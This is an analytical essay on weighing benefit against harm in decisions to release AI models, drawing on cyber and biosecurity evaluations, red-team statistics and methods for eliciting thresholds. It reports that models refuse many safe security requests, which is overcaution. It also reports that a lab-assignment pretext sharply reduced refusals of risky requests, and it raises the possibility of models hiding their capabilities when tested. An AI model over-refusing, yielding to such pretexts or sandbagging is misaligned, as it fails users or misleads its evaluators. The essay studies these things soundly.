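Researchers usually test usefulness and risk in separate studies, with different tasks and different versions of the model. This is a problem for release decisions because safeguards affect both usefulness and risk. If a developer measures benefit without safeguards and harm with them, the two scores together don't describe either version of the model.

In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) score benefit and harm on the same tasks. They gave models three requests about each of 430 known software vulnerabilities: find and explain the flaw, demonstrate it, and turn it into a working attack. Requests for explanations counted as safe, and requests for working attacks counted as risky. For the demonstrations, three security experts judged how much of an attacker's work each would do. A model's safe utility is the share of safe requests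 it completes, and its threat score is the share of risky requests it completes.

The two scores were closely linked across the ten models. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. The three open-weight models hardly ever refused, and they had both the highest safe utility (62% to 68%) and the highest threat scores (59% to 64%). No model was good at telling low-risk demonstrations from high-risk ones. The five models that refused every risky request also refused all 157 low-risk demonstrations, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 refused low-risk demonstrations more often than high-risk ones (93% compared with 76%).

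These scores depend on where the line between safe and risky falls. Pairs of experts put a demonstration on the same side of the main line 82% of the time. When Saebo and colleagues used a stricter line that counted fewer demonstrations as safe, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 overtook the open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on safe utility, by 66% to 63%. Claiming that a request was for a lab assignment also lowered the share of risky requests that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra correctly refused, from 55% to 21%.

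Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, does something similar for biology assistants but keeps four measures separate: accuracy on ordinary biology questions, accuracy on questions about hazardous knowledge, how often safeguards interfere with legitimate questions, and how much more often they interfere with dual-use questions than with harmless ones. One version of an assistant beats another only if it is at least as good on all four and better on at least one. Mahato calls the set of unbeaten versions a frontier.

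A frontier shows which combinations of usefulness and risk a developer can achieve, but the developer needs contours to choose between them. The best set of safeguards is the one whose point on the frontier lies on the highest contour.

Mahato's results also show that an added safeguard can appear effective when the model provider's own refusals are responsible. Two of six combinations of model and added safeguard passed the main test, but those refusals accounted for the entire effect, and the added safeguards contributed nothing or slightly reduced it. On 104 new pairs of harmless and adversarial questions, both combinations still stopped more of the adversarial ones. But they also interfered with so many harmless questions that Mahato could rule out only interference rates above 52% and 41%, when the limit was 20%. None of the automated graders was reliable enough to show what dangerous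 content remained in the answers, and Mahato does not claim that the safeguards reduce biological risk.

Both projects test models without human users or a baseline for comparison, so neither measures benefit or harm as the contour defines them. A threat score of 60% does not mean a harm level of 0.60, because the contour's harm axis measures how often novices succeed at one particular task. A developer can still use these tests to see how much usefulness it gives up by tightening its safeguards.

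### Why benefit gets less attention

In drug trials, researchers usually treat effectiveness as the primary outcome and side effects as secondary. Manski (2023) criticises this practice in *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage*, because the best dose depends on both. AI developers seem to do the opposite when they assess a model before release. They run trials with people to measure harmful uplift, but often rely on benchmarks to measure benefit. For example, the benchmark in OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* uses 100 routine laboratory tasks to test how well AI agents interpret experimental data, not how much they help scientists.

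Researchers have run many trials of useful applications. Vaccaro and colleagues criticise research on people working with AI for concentrating on constructive uses and neglecting malicious ones. But trials of useful applications rarely test the model a developer is about to release. In medicine, *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) reports that the models in published studies were on average about 4 months behind the newest ones in early 2023 and about 18 months behind by the second quarter of 2026. Randomised trials used especially old models.

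Large trials can measure the benefits of AI. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covers 47 courses and 7,200 enrolments over three semesters. A developer with a few weeks before release doesn't have time for a trial like that, but it could run a smaller one with the users it expects to benefit most.

A poor estimate of benefit can distort a release decision as much as a poor estimate of harm. With a harm of 0.10, model A needs a benefit of about 0.64 to reach the contour. Suppose its benefit of 0.80 came from a benchmark that the model took alone, and legitimate users working with it would succeed only 60% of the time. The developer would then release a model that it should have withheld. A developer may also withhold a model that it should have released if the benchmark leaves out the tasks for which people find the model most useful.

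### From uplift to real harm

Even a perfect trial would show only how often novices succeed. To calculate expected harm, as Anterola and colleagues do, a developer also needs the number of attempts and the harm from each success. Experiments can't measure these, so researchers estimate them by asking experts or extrapolating from past attacks.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. Both groups estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, under various assumptions about AI. The figures below are the experts' medians.

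| Assumption | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| No particular assumption | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI lets half of non-experts make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with protection against misuse of the models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

If these estimates are right, safeguards outside the model matter about as much as the model itself. The same novice success rate could mean a yearly risk of 1.25% without DNA screening and stronger safeguards, and 0.4% with them. A contour that a panel drew for one of these conditions would be wrong for the other.

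There are reasons to doubt the estimates of epidemic risk, though. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Forecasters overestimated how well novices would do in the laboratory trial. They predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% and 6.6% did. Neither error proves that the estimates of epidemic risk are wrong, but those estimates are harder to make, and no one can check them against a record of similar events.

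GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* converts test results into risk with a simple model based on historical cases, expert judgement and the frequency of comparable events. In one scenario, AI increases the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and a study of how attackers would carry out an attack also gives worrying results. The yearly probability that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. GovAI equates this increase with about 10,000 expected deaths a year, or $120 billion in damage, which implies roughly 2 million deaths per epidemic. Expert reviewers reached similar median figures, but all the forecasts were highly uncertain.

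The two sources give different estimates of how much risk a given gain in novices' ability adds. GovAI estimates that a 10-point gain adds 0.5 percentage points of yearly risk. The surveyed experts estimated that a change letting half of all non-experts succeed would add 0.95 points. If risk rose in proportion to ability, GovAI's figure would be about two and a half times as high per point. The comparison is rough because the two sources define the epidemic differently, and the first few points of ability may matter more than later ones. A developer could still reasonably use either estimate.

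A disagreement of that size is enough to change the decision on model A. Model A raises the novices' success by 0.052, and at its benefit of 0.80 the contour allows a rise of about 0.103. If real attackers gained twice as much from the model as the novices did, harm would rise to 0.152 and model A would fall just outside the contour. The number of extra attacks would also double if attackers made twice as many attempts as the panel assumed. An error in the other direction would change the decision on model B. If attackers gained only half as much as the novices, its harm would be 0.109 instead of 0.17, well within the limit of 0.165.

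If the panel's questions stated the expected number of attacks and deaths, the developer can correct such an error later without interviewing everyone again.

### Sampling error

Suppose now that the novices' test predicts real attacks perfectly and that the developer knows model A's benefit to be exactly 0.80. The developer then has only to check whether harm is below 0.151. If 5 of 50 attempts at the harmful task succeed, the measured rate is 0.10, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.21. The true rate could be below the baseline or above anything the developer would accept, so the test settles nothing. With 20 successes in 200 attempts, the measured rate is the same but the upper end of the interval falls to about 0.149, just inside the contour. (These are Wilson intervals, a common approximation. The exact method gives 0.03 to 0.22 for the smaller test and an upper end of 0.150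 for the larger one.)

The developer was lucky to get 20 successes, because 21 would have put the upper end of the interval outside the contour. If model A's true rate is 0.10, a test with 200 attempts will produce 21 or more successes about 44% of the time. At that rate, the developer would need about 450 attempts to have a 95% chance of showing that harm is below 0.151, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. That is nearly six times the number of people who had access to AI in the laboratory trial.

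Models close to the contour need far larger tests. Model B's harm of 0.17 exceeds its limit by only 0.005. The developer would need about 22,000 attempts to distinguish the harm from the limit, even if it knew the model's benefit exactly.

These calculations assume that every attempt is independent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, explains how to correct for groups of related attempts. If each group contains m attempts and the correlation between attempts in the same group is ρ, the effective number of attempts is roughly

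n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If 20 novices made 10 attempts each and ρ were 0.1, the 200 attempts would provide only as much information as about 105 independent attempts. The upper end of the interval would rise to about 0.17, and model A would no longer pass.

Published results often leave out the information that this correction requires. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and found 4 prompts for which the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal. It did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that sometimes lead to harm, but not the share of responses that are harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

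The benefit estimate also has sampling error. If the figure of 0.80 came from 40 successes in 50 attempts by legitimate users, its 95% interval is about 0.67 to 0.89. The highest acceptable harm could then be anywhere from 0.11 to 0.175. If a developer tests harm 200 times and benefit only 50 times, uncertainty about the benefit may be what prevents a release.

### How sure to be before release

No test can make a developer completely certain, so it needs a rule for how much certainty is enough. Let L be the cost of releasing a model that belongs on the wrong side of the contour, divided by the cost of needlessly delaying one that belongs on the right side. Kaur's rule is to release only if the expected cost of release is no greater than the expected cost of delay, which means

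P(wrong side) × L ≤ P(right side), or equivalently P(right side) ≥ L/(1 + L).

If wrongly releasing a model is as bad as wrongly withholding it, a probability of 0.50 that release is the right decision is enough. If a wrong release is 10 times as bad, the developer needs a probability of 0.91, and if it is 100 times as bad, 0.99.

The table applies this rule to model A, again with a known benefit of 0.80. It assumes that before the test the developer considered every harm level from 0 to 1 equally likely.

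| Harmful successes | 95% interval | Probability that harm is below 0.151 | Largest L that permits release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 50 | 0.044 to 0.214 | 0.80 | About 4 |
| 20 of 200 | 0.066 to 0.149 | 0.98 | About 45 |
| 27 of 270 | 0.070 to 0.142 | 0.99 | Just over 100 |

With L at 100, the test of 200 attempts is no longer enough to justify release, even though its whole interval lies inside the contour. If the benefit estimate also came from only 50 attempts, with 40 successes, the probability for that test would fall from 0.98 to about 0.93, and the developer could release only if L were below about 14.

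Rules that don't mention L still imply a value for it. A developer that requires the whole 95% interval to lie inside the contour accepts about a 2.5% chance of a wrong release, which implies an L of about 39. The EffTox design for cancer trials drops a dose only when it is more than 90% likely to break one of the limits. This implies an L of one ninth, which means that wrongly dropping a dose counts as nine times as bad as wrongly keeping one.

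### Tests that find no harm

For very rare harms, the usual result is that the model produced nothing harmful at all. How much this should reassure a developer depends on how likely the same result would have been with an unsafe model. Kaur divides the probability of a clean result from an unsafe model by its probability from an acceptable one. The developer multiplies its prior odds, the odds before the test that the model is unsafe, by this ratio. It should release only if the ratio is no greater than

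1/(L × prior odds).

With L at 100 and even prior odds, the limit is 0.01, so a clean result would have to be at least 100 times as likely from an acceptable model as from an unsafe one. A developer that already thinks the model is probably safe needs less evidence. If the developer puts the odds of an unsafe model at 1 to 4, the limit rises to 0.04.

To turn these limits into sample sizes, Kaur assumes that an acceptable model produces harmful output half as often as an unsafe one. The table shows how many independent prompts, none producing harmful output, a developer would need at even prior odds.

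| Harmful outputs from an unsafe model | Prompts needed, L = 10 | Prompts needed, L = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 prompts | 458 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The number of prompts needed depends much more on the rarity of the harm than on L. It only doubles if a wrong release is ten times as bad, but grows tenfold if the harm is ten times as rare. The largest of the eight benchmarks that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, which is enough for the first row only. Another widely used benchmark has 520, and an unsafe model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts would pass it without a failure 59% of the time.

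Skilled red-teaming can give stronger evidence than a list of prompts. Suppose a team gets harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails to get harmful output from a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, and three independent failures are enough for an L of 100. But a hundred prompts from one tester who adapts each prompt to the last answer count as one attempt. The developer also has to measure the team's success rate on a model that it knows to be unsafe. Even then, the measured rate will be too high for the new model if that model can tell it is being tested and hides what it can do.

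A clean result is also weak evidence about real use unless the test prompts resemble real requests. Kaur compared two popular benchmarks with 9,089 queries from real users and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. But most of the queries came from ordinary users, and the benchmarks may be closer to what attackers write.

### Large and small mistakes

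Kaur's rule has a weakness when a developer combines it with a contour, because it uses a single value of L for every wrong release, however bad. Releasing a model on the contour is as good as releasing none, so releasing one just outside it is a very small mistake. Model B is so close to the contour that, if the contour is right, the 22,000 attempts needed to find out which side it is on would not be worth running. Releasing a model with a harm of 0.50 would be a far worse mistake, even if the developer had been equally sure of both models beforehand.

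An alternative is to consider how large each mistake could be. Manski favours minimax regret for choosing doses when trials have tested only some of them. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice in hindsight, and minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

As a rough illustration, suppose model A's benefit is 0.80, its harm is between 0.04 and 0.21, and the exchange rate is a constant 2.8. If harm is 0.21, releasing the model is worse than withholding it by about 0.15 on the benefit scale. If harm is 0.04, withholding it gives up about 0.32. Minimax regret therefore favours release after only 50 attempts, whereas Kaur's rule would require more testing for any L above about 4. Minimax regret would instead favour withholding if the developer weighted regret from a wrong release more than about twice as heavily as regret from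 a delay. A constant exchange rate also understates the regret of releasing for this developer, who demands more benefit per unit of harm as harm grows.

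## Whose indifference counts

The calculations so far use one developer's contour. Someone else could agree with every measurement of a model and still draw a different contour, and the choice of contour can determine whether the developer releases the model.

Suppose the developer also interviews a security expert. The expert's contour is a straight line from (0.20, 0) through the baseline, (0.50, 0.048), to (1, 0.128). The expert therefore always wants 6.25 percentage points more benefit for each extra point of harm, whereas the developer wants roughly two to four.

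| | Highest acceptable harm at model A's benefit (0.80) | Verdict on model A (harm 0.10) | Highest acceptable harm at model B's benefit (0.85) | Verdict on model B (harm 0.17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0.151 | Release | 0.165 | Withhold |
| Security expert | 0.096 | Withhold | 0.104 | Withhold |

The developer and the expert agree about model B, although only the developer finds it a close call. They disagree about model A, which the expert would accept only if its benefit were at least 0.825.

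### Why people name different points

People's indifference points differ partly because they have different things to gain and lose. The developer earns money from a release, and legitimate users get a useful tool. A security expert may have spent years dealing with the results of attacks. Most of the people an attack could hurt have no particular stake in the model's success, and some will never use it.

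Evans argues that people give too much weight to goods that are close to them and personally meaningful, such as a scientist's enjoyment of research, and too little to goods that come later or go to strangers. Decisions about dual-use research are therefore likely to be skewed if they are left to scientists or any other single group, including security experts, who see the attacks more clearly than the benefits.

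People can also disagree about the facts. In 2011, two studies showed that researchers could modify H5N1 bird flu to spread between ferrets, which stand in for humans in influenza research. A US advisory board recommended withholding key details of the methods, then reversed its decision in 2012 after the researchers revised their papers. Evans recounts that supporters said such work would help produce drugs and vaccines. One of them, Bill Sheridan, who worked for a drug company, said a halt would leave firms unable to develop antivirals. Critics doubted that a natural pandemic virus would carry the same mutations, and Evans adds that manufacturers could not have made enough vaccine in any case. Both sides presumably wanted fewer people to die of influenza, and much of their dispute was about whether the research would help.

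### Telling beliefs from values

The expert's contour may likewise be stricter because the expert believes there will be more attacks than the developer expects, or because the expert gives each attack more weight relative to the benefit. Giving everyone the same figures is supposed to rule out the difference in belief, but an expert who doesn't believe the figures may use their own without saying so.

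To find out, the interviewer can first ask how many attempts a year each person expects, then ask for an indifference point based on that forecast. Suppose the developer expects 20 attempts and the expert 40, and they agree about the damage a successful attack would do. At a benefit of 0.80, the expert's limit is 0.096, which is 0.048 above the baseline. The interviewer then asks the expert to assume 20 attempts. Any given uplift would now cause half as many extra attacks, so an expert who cares only about the number of attacks should accept a rise twice as large, which puts the limit at 0.144.

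| Expert's limit when assuming 20 attempts | Likely source of the disagreement |
|---|---|
| 0.144 | Almost entirely the number of attempts |
| 0.120 | Partly the number of attempts, partly how bad an attack is |
| 0.096 | How bad an attack is, or the expert ignored the new figure |

The last answer is ambiguous, so the interviewer should check for insensitivity to scope by trying a much larger number, such as 200 attempts. In *Patient Preference Information* (2016), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that people who complete a preference survey on their own first take a tutorial and a quiz, because those who don't understand a question may answer an easier one instead.

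How bad an attack would be is also partly a factual question. Two people may disagree about how many deaths it would cause, or about how much benefit would make up for one death. The interviewer can vary the number of deaths, as with the number of attempts. Any disagreement that remains when both numbers are fixed is about values.

Evidence can narrow only the disagreement about attempts or deaths, and perhaps not by much, given how widely expert forecasts of biological attacks differ.

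Averaging the panel's beliefs and values separately can overrule a unanimous panel. Suppose one panellist expects 10 attempts a year and gives each successful attack a badness of 6, while another expects 60 and gives each a badness of 1. Both products are 60, and both panellists accept a harm of up to 0.14 at a benefit of 0.80. The average forecast is 35 and the average badness is 3.5, which gives a product of about 122. This cuts the acceptable rise in harm by about half and lowers the limit to 0.093, so the developer would withhold model A even though both panellists would release it.

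That result may be right, but at least one of the panellists must be mistaken about the number of attempts. If the true number is 60, the first panellist would want to withhold model A after learning it. The panel should therefore discuss the forecasts before anyone relies on its agreement.

### Ways to combine the answers

**Averaging.** The developer's and the expert's limits for model A average about 0.12, so the developer would release it. Averaging uses everyone's answer, but the result depends on whether the harm limits or the required benefits are averaged. For example, a third model might have a benefit of 0.71 and a harm of 0.10. At that benefit, the developer's harm limit is 0.123 and the expert's is 0.082. These average 0.102, so the model passes. At that harm, the developer requires a benefit of 0.64 and the expert requires 0.825. These average 0.73, so the model fails.

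Averaging also rewards exaggeration. An expert who wants to stop model A can claim to accept no increase in harm, which means a limit of 0.048. The average then falls to just under 0.10, and the developer has to withhold the model. If the developer anticipates this and claims a limit of 0.16, the average rises to 0.104 and model A passes again. After a few rounds, the average would mostly reflect who exaggerated more.

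**Taking the stricter limit.** Under this rule the limit is 0.096 and the developer withholds model A. The rule protects people who would bear the harm if someone on the panel shares their concerns. However, it gives every member a veto, and adding members can make the limit stricter but never looser. A single mistaken answer can also set the limit. If each member has a 5% chance of misunderstanding the questions and giving a far too strict answer, a panel of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one such answer. The developer could use the second- or third-strictest answer instead, but that would overrule the strictest member, who may have the most to lose.

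**Deliberation to consensus.** The panel talks until it agrees on a limit. This suits disagreements about facts, because the expert may know about attacks the developer has never heard of, and the developer knows more about the model. But people may give in to a senior or confident colleague without changing their minds. The interviewer can check for this by asking each member for a private limit before and after the discussion. If the panel agrees on 0.11 but the expert's private limit is still 0.096, the expert has given in without being persuaded.

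The panel also has to decide in advance what happens if it can't agree. If the default is to withhold the model, anyone who opposes release can block it by refusing to agree, but if the default is to let the developer decide alone, the developer has little reason to compromise.

**Voting.** Each member votes on whether to release a particular model. Suppose three people join the developer and the expert: a legitimate user with a limit of 0.14 and two members of the public with limits of 0.08 and 0.09. Model A loses three votes to two, although its harm is within the average limit of 0.111. When people vote according to their limits, a model passes only if its harm is within the median limit, which here is the expert's 0.096. Exaggerating doesn't help much with a median, which would still be 0.096 if the developer claimed a limit of 0.30 instead of 0.151.

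But a vote doesn't measure how strongly people feel, so a majority who expect to benefit can impose a risk on a minority who don't. The result also depends on who sits on the panel. If a second user with a limit of 0.14 replaced one of the members of the public, model A would win three votes to two. A developer that appoints the panel can therefore get the result it wants without anyone giving a dishonest answer.

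For a routine release, the best of these methods seems to be taking the median of the panel members' private answers after they have discussed the facts, as long as someone other than the developer appoints the panel. The two members of the public, or people like them, would still be exposed to decisions they voted against.

### The developer's commercial interest

A developer that makes money from releases has a reason to name a high limit for harm, and its staff may do so without noticing. Asking them about an identical model from a competitor can reveal this bias. If they accept a harm of 0.151 for their own model but only 0.11 for the competitor's, the difference probably reflects their interests. The test detects only unconscious bias, since staff who want to hide their interest will give the same answer both times.

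The developer can also commit to a limit before testing the model, so that nobody can fit the limit to the results. This helps less if the staff can already guess the results from an earlier model. A stronger measure is to let the developer supply facts about the model but leave the developer's limit out of the calculation. The developer may still run the tests, though, and if it can choose a test that makes a harm of 0.15 look like 0.10, the model will pass a limit of 0.12 that it should fail.

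Many experts share these concerns. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), by Schuett, Choi and colleagues at institutions including the University of Oxford and the OECD, asked experts in 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements. Of 379 people invited, 166 took part, though many skipped some questions. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), the statement that conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds averaged 1.54, the second-highest score in the survey. Participants also agreed that companies may downplay risks to stay within a threshold (1.44). The highest-scoring statement was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56).

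The survey also asked who should set thresholds.

| Who should set thresholds | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society, affected people and others | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The last of these was the least popular statement in the survey. Participants still wanted input from companies (1.12), about as much as from the people most affected by the risks (1.04). They were less keen on input from the general public (0.66), and some warned that the public may lack the technical knowledge to contribute much.

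Private-sector participants tended to oppose separate thresholds for open models (−0.42), while other participants tended to support them (0.52). Private-sector participants were also less convinced that a company should notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.50 compared with 1.33). These differences are consistent with interests affecting judgement, but the private-sector group was small and included people who weren't AI developers.

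Schuett and colleagues also report on a public consultation with 45 participants. Twelve stressed expert assessment as a way to set thresholds, and eight stressed public consultation. The organisers advertised the consultation through the OECD's AI website, email and LinkedIn, so the participants probably already followed AI policy. Neither exercise measures the views of the public exposed to the risks.

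The survey gives only indirect support to elicited thresholds. Participants mildly favoured basing risk thresholds on expert opinion (0.63) or cost-benefit analysis (0.59). They were neutral (−0.02) about using the risks people seem to accept in everyday activities such as driving. But researchers infer that acceptance from behaviour, and the survey had no statement about asking people directly which trade-offs they would accept.

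### What regulators do with patients' trade-offs

Medical regulators ask people directly how much risk they would accept for a benefit. In the best-known example, the FDA and the research institute RTI International surveyed 540 American adults with obesity about weight-loss devices. According to *Patients at the center of regulatory decisions*, respondents assessed hypothetical devices that differed in effectiveness, side effects, surgery and diet restrictions. The researchers used these choices to calculate the highest risk of death that patients would accept for a given weight loss, and the smallest weight loss they would require for a given risk.

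These results are indifference points. For example, to accept a 0.01% risk of death, a risk-tolerant patient would need to lose about 10% of their body weight and keep it off for five years. Slides from the University of California, San Francisco, give another point from the study, at which a 30% weight loss makes up for a 1.2% risk of death.

The researchers grouped respondents by their tolerance for risk and estimated what share would prefer a given device to having none, so the FDA did not have to reduce the answers to one average patient. In its 2016 guidance, the FDA explains that the case for approving a device is stronger if a significant number of reasonable, well-informed patients would accept it. The agency can also approve a device for only some patients. In its hypothetical example, a knee implant gives a disappointing average benefit but helps people in the most pain enough to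 justify the risk, so the FDA could approve it for them alone.

The study contributed to the approval of the Maestro Rechargeable System, an implant that treats obesity by blocking signals in a nerve. According to the FDA's summary of the evidence, *MAESTRO RECHARGEABLE SYSTEM*, in all three trials the device met its safety goal but missed its effectiveness goal. The Gray Sheet's *FDA Weighs Patients' Risk Tolerance in Approving Obesity Device* reports that the agency approved it anyway, relying partly on the study's survey. RTI International calls this the first time that a patient preference study had affected the approval of a new device, but concedes in *Giving Patients a Voice in Regulatory Decisions* that nobody can say how much the study influenced the decision.

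Uptake was slow at first. By 2020, the FDA had used such evidence in five completed decisions on medical devices, according to *Integrating the Voice of the Patient Into the Medical Device Regulatory Process*, which attributes this partly to uncertainty about how to design the studies. The FDA's page *Patient Preference Information (PPI) in Medical Device Decision Making* describes one example. Home dialysis can have rare but serious complications, so a trained partner normally has to be present. A manufacturer's study showed that some patients would accept the risk of doing it alone, and this informed the FDA's decision to widen the approved uses of its device.

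In March 2026 the FDA replaced its 2016 guidance with *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information Over the Total Product Life Cycle*, which covers more types of decision, including enforcement. Manufacturers still don't have to submit preference studies, and the guidance isn't binding on them or the FDA. A regulator can therefore use elicited trade-offs as evidence without being bound by them, and a developer or government could use a panel's contour the same way.

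### Consent of third parties

The comparison with medicine fails here, as it did with cancer trials, because patients accept a risk to themselves, whereas a release imposes it on others. If 80% of patients would accept the Maestro implant, the other 20% can refuse it, but releasing model A because 80% of the public would accept the risk still exposes everyone else to it. Some of them may live in countries where the developer doesn't offer the model.

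Parents who decide for a child are a closer parallel, and the FDA may consider their preferences too. But a parent is responsible for the child and usually wants what is best for them, and the child receives both the benefit and the risk of the treatment. A developer has no such relationship with the victims of an attack.

A developer could still interview a random sample of people who would be exposed to the harm. Their answers would show whether the developer's contour was unusually lenient. If most people in the sample named a limit below 0.10, the developer would have a hard time defending one of 0.151. But the sample could not consent for everyone else, and the developer could not wait for everyone to agree, because somebody would object to almost any release.

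Withholding a model affects third parties too. If model A would have helped researchers find a treatment sooner, the patients who had to wait never agreed to the delay. So whether the model is released or withheld, somebody is deciding for people who haven't consented. An elected government has a better claim to make that decision than a company that profits from one of the options, although no government represents everyone a widely available model might affect.

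## Calculating thresholds instead of eliciting them

A developer or a government would not need a panel if it could calculate when releasing a model and withholding it are equally good. Four works from 2026 attempt all or part of this calculation, mainly for AI models that find flaws in software. Each describes how a release would change attacks and defence, assigns numbers to those changes, and compares different forms of access. Some numbers are measurements, but many are guesses or value judgements.

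### How fast attackers find substitutes

Commey argues that withholding a model delays only people who lack a substitute. State agencies and organised criminals may get one by stealing a model, training their own or using a foreign release. Commey assumes that such attackers find a substitute at a constant rate of λ_S per year, so their average wait is 1/λ_S years. The faster they find one, the less harm withholding prevents.

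In the simplest version, each unit of capability that attackers gain causes α of harm a year, and each unit that defenders gain prevents β. Commey calls α/β the offence-defence exchange rate. (The exchange rate in earlier sections is different, because it expresses a person's values.) Broad release and controlled access are equally good when λ_S equals

λ* = ρθ / (1 − θ), where θ = −ρΨ(0) / (α q_S).

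Here ρ is the discount rate on future years, and q_S is the capability the AI model gives attackers. Ψ(0) is how much better release would be than control if attackers could never find a substitute, and is normally negative. θ is therefore the net yearly loss from release in that case, as a share of the yearly harm attackers could do with the model. If θ is between 0 and 1, the developer should keep control if attackers would find a substitute more slowly than λ*, and release if they would find one faster. So λ* is an indifference point measured in substitution speed.

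The table applies this formula to Commey's illustrative figures for open weights with safeguards, keeping β at 1 and varying only α. In those figures, attackers find a substitute at a rate of 0.95 a year, or after about 13 months on average.

| α/β | λ* per year | Average wait at the threshold | Better policy at λ_S = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 2.6 years | Release |
| 1.5 | 0.76 | 1.3 years | Release |
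| 2 | 1.13 | 0.9 years | Control |

A threshold may not exist. If casual misuse or irreversible losses are bad enough, control is better no matter how fast attackers find substitutes. If the wider benefits are large enough, release is always better.

Commey also compares four policies in a more detailed version, in which harm grows disproportionately as attackers' lead over defenders increases. With the illustrative figures, the best policy gives selected defenders the model 1.72 years before everyone else. It scores −1.067, slightly better than immediate open weights with safeguards at −1.112. Permanent control scores −1.459, and open weights with minimal restrictions score −1.955.

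A head start is useful only if defenders finish their work before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at a rate of μ per year and the window lasts τ years, the probability of this is

[μ / (μ + λ_S)] × [1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)].

With Commey's μ of 2.5, defenders have about a 60% chance of succeeding in a six-month window, and only a 72% chance even if the window is unlimited. In a less favourable case, with μ at 0.5 and λ_S at 4, they have only an 11% chance in a full year.

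### The moving baseline

In these calculations, the baseline changes after the decision. According to Commey, the UK AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In the institute's 2025 tests, the lag was six to ten months. If a developer withholds a model, a similar one may therefore be available within a few months anyway.

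Suppose the invented developer withholds model A, and six months later a rival publishes an equally capable open-weight model. Over two years, withholding gives six months at (0.50, 0.048) and eighteen at (0.80, 0.10), an average of (0.725, 0.087). Releasing model A immediately would add 0.075 of benefit and 0.013 of harm. Each is a quarter of the corresponding uplift over today's baseline, so the ratio of benefit to harm is the same. A person with a constant exchange rate would reach the same verdict as before, but the choice would make less difference.

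The decision can change if attackers adopt the rival's model sooner than legitimate users do. Employers may ban foreign models, for example, or small organisations may lack the hardware. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, published the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after announcing it, but recommends running it on at least 64 accelerator chips. If legitimate users needed a year to switch and attackers only six months, withholding model A would lead to an average benefit of 0.65 and an average harm of 0.087. Release would then add 0.15 of benefit for the same 0.013 of harm. The security expert from the previous section, who wants 6.25 points of benefit for each point of harm, would require only about 0.08 of benefit, so would now release model A.

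However, a developer can't assume that a rival's release makes its own harmless. Tse and colleagues point out that most evaluations don't systematically compare models with existing tools. A developer also can't tell from a comparison on release day how much harm open weights will do later, because outsiders can weaken the safeguards with further training.

Rivals also respond to each other. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that the advantages of being first can push firms to release too early, while the chance to learn from a rival's experience can make them wait too long. Commey's calculation treats the speed of substitution as given, so it ignores the possibility that one developer's decision affects when others release.

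### A head start for defenders

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) calculates how long a head start should be. It models a race between an attacker and a defender over software flaws. The attacker has to find a flaw and build a working attack. The defender has to find the flaw and write, test and ship a patch, which users take another nine weeks to install everywhere. The attacker can also study a shipped patch to work out what it fixes. In each one-week round, each side tries one step, and its chance of success depends on which AI model it has.

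If a step succeeds with probability κ each week, it takes 1/κ weeks on average. The weekly probabilities in the paper imply these average times for a single flaw, when the attacker builds an attack without using the patch:

| Who has which model | Attack ready | Patch shipped |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Claude Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
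| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving both sides the better model speeds up both, but it puts the defender further behind. The defender comes out ahead only when the attacker still has the older model.

The developer chooses a number of weeks, W, during which only defenders have the new model. It can also release the model to everyone at once (W = 0) or withhold it from both sides. Its payoff is

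defender's welfare − c × (weeks for which attackers lack the new model),

where c is the cost of each week's delay. The unit is the damage from using one attack for a week before anybody has installed a patch. For Mythos Preview, Landolt and colleagues find that the best window is 24 weeks. Compared with immediate public release, it saves 3.48 units and reduces the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 per round.

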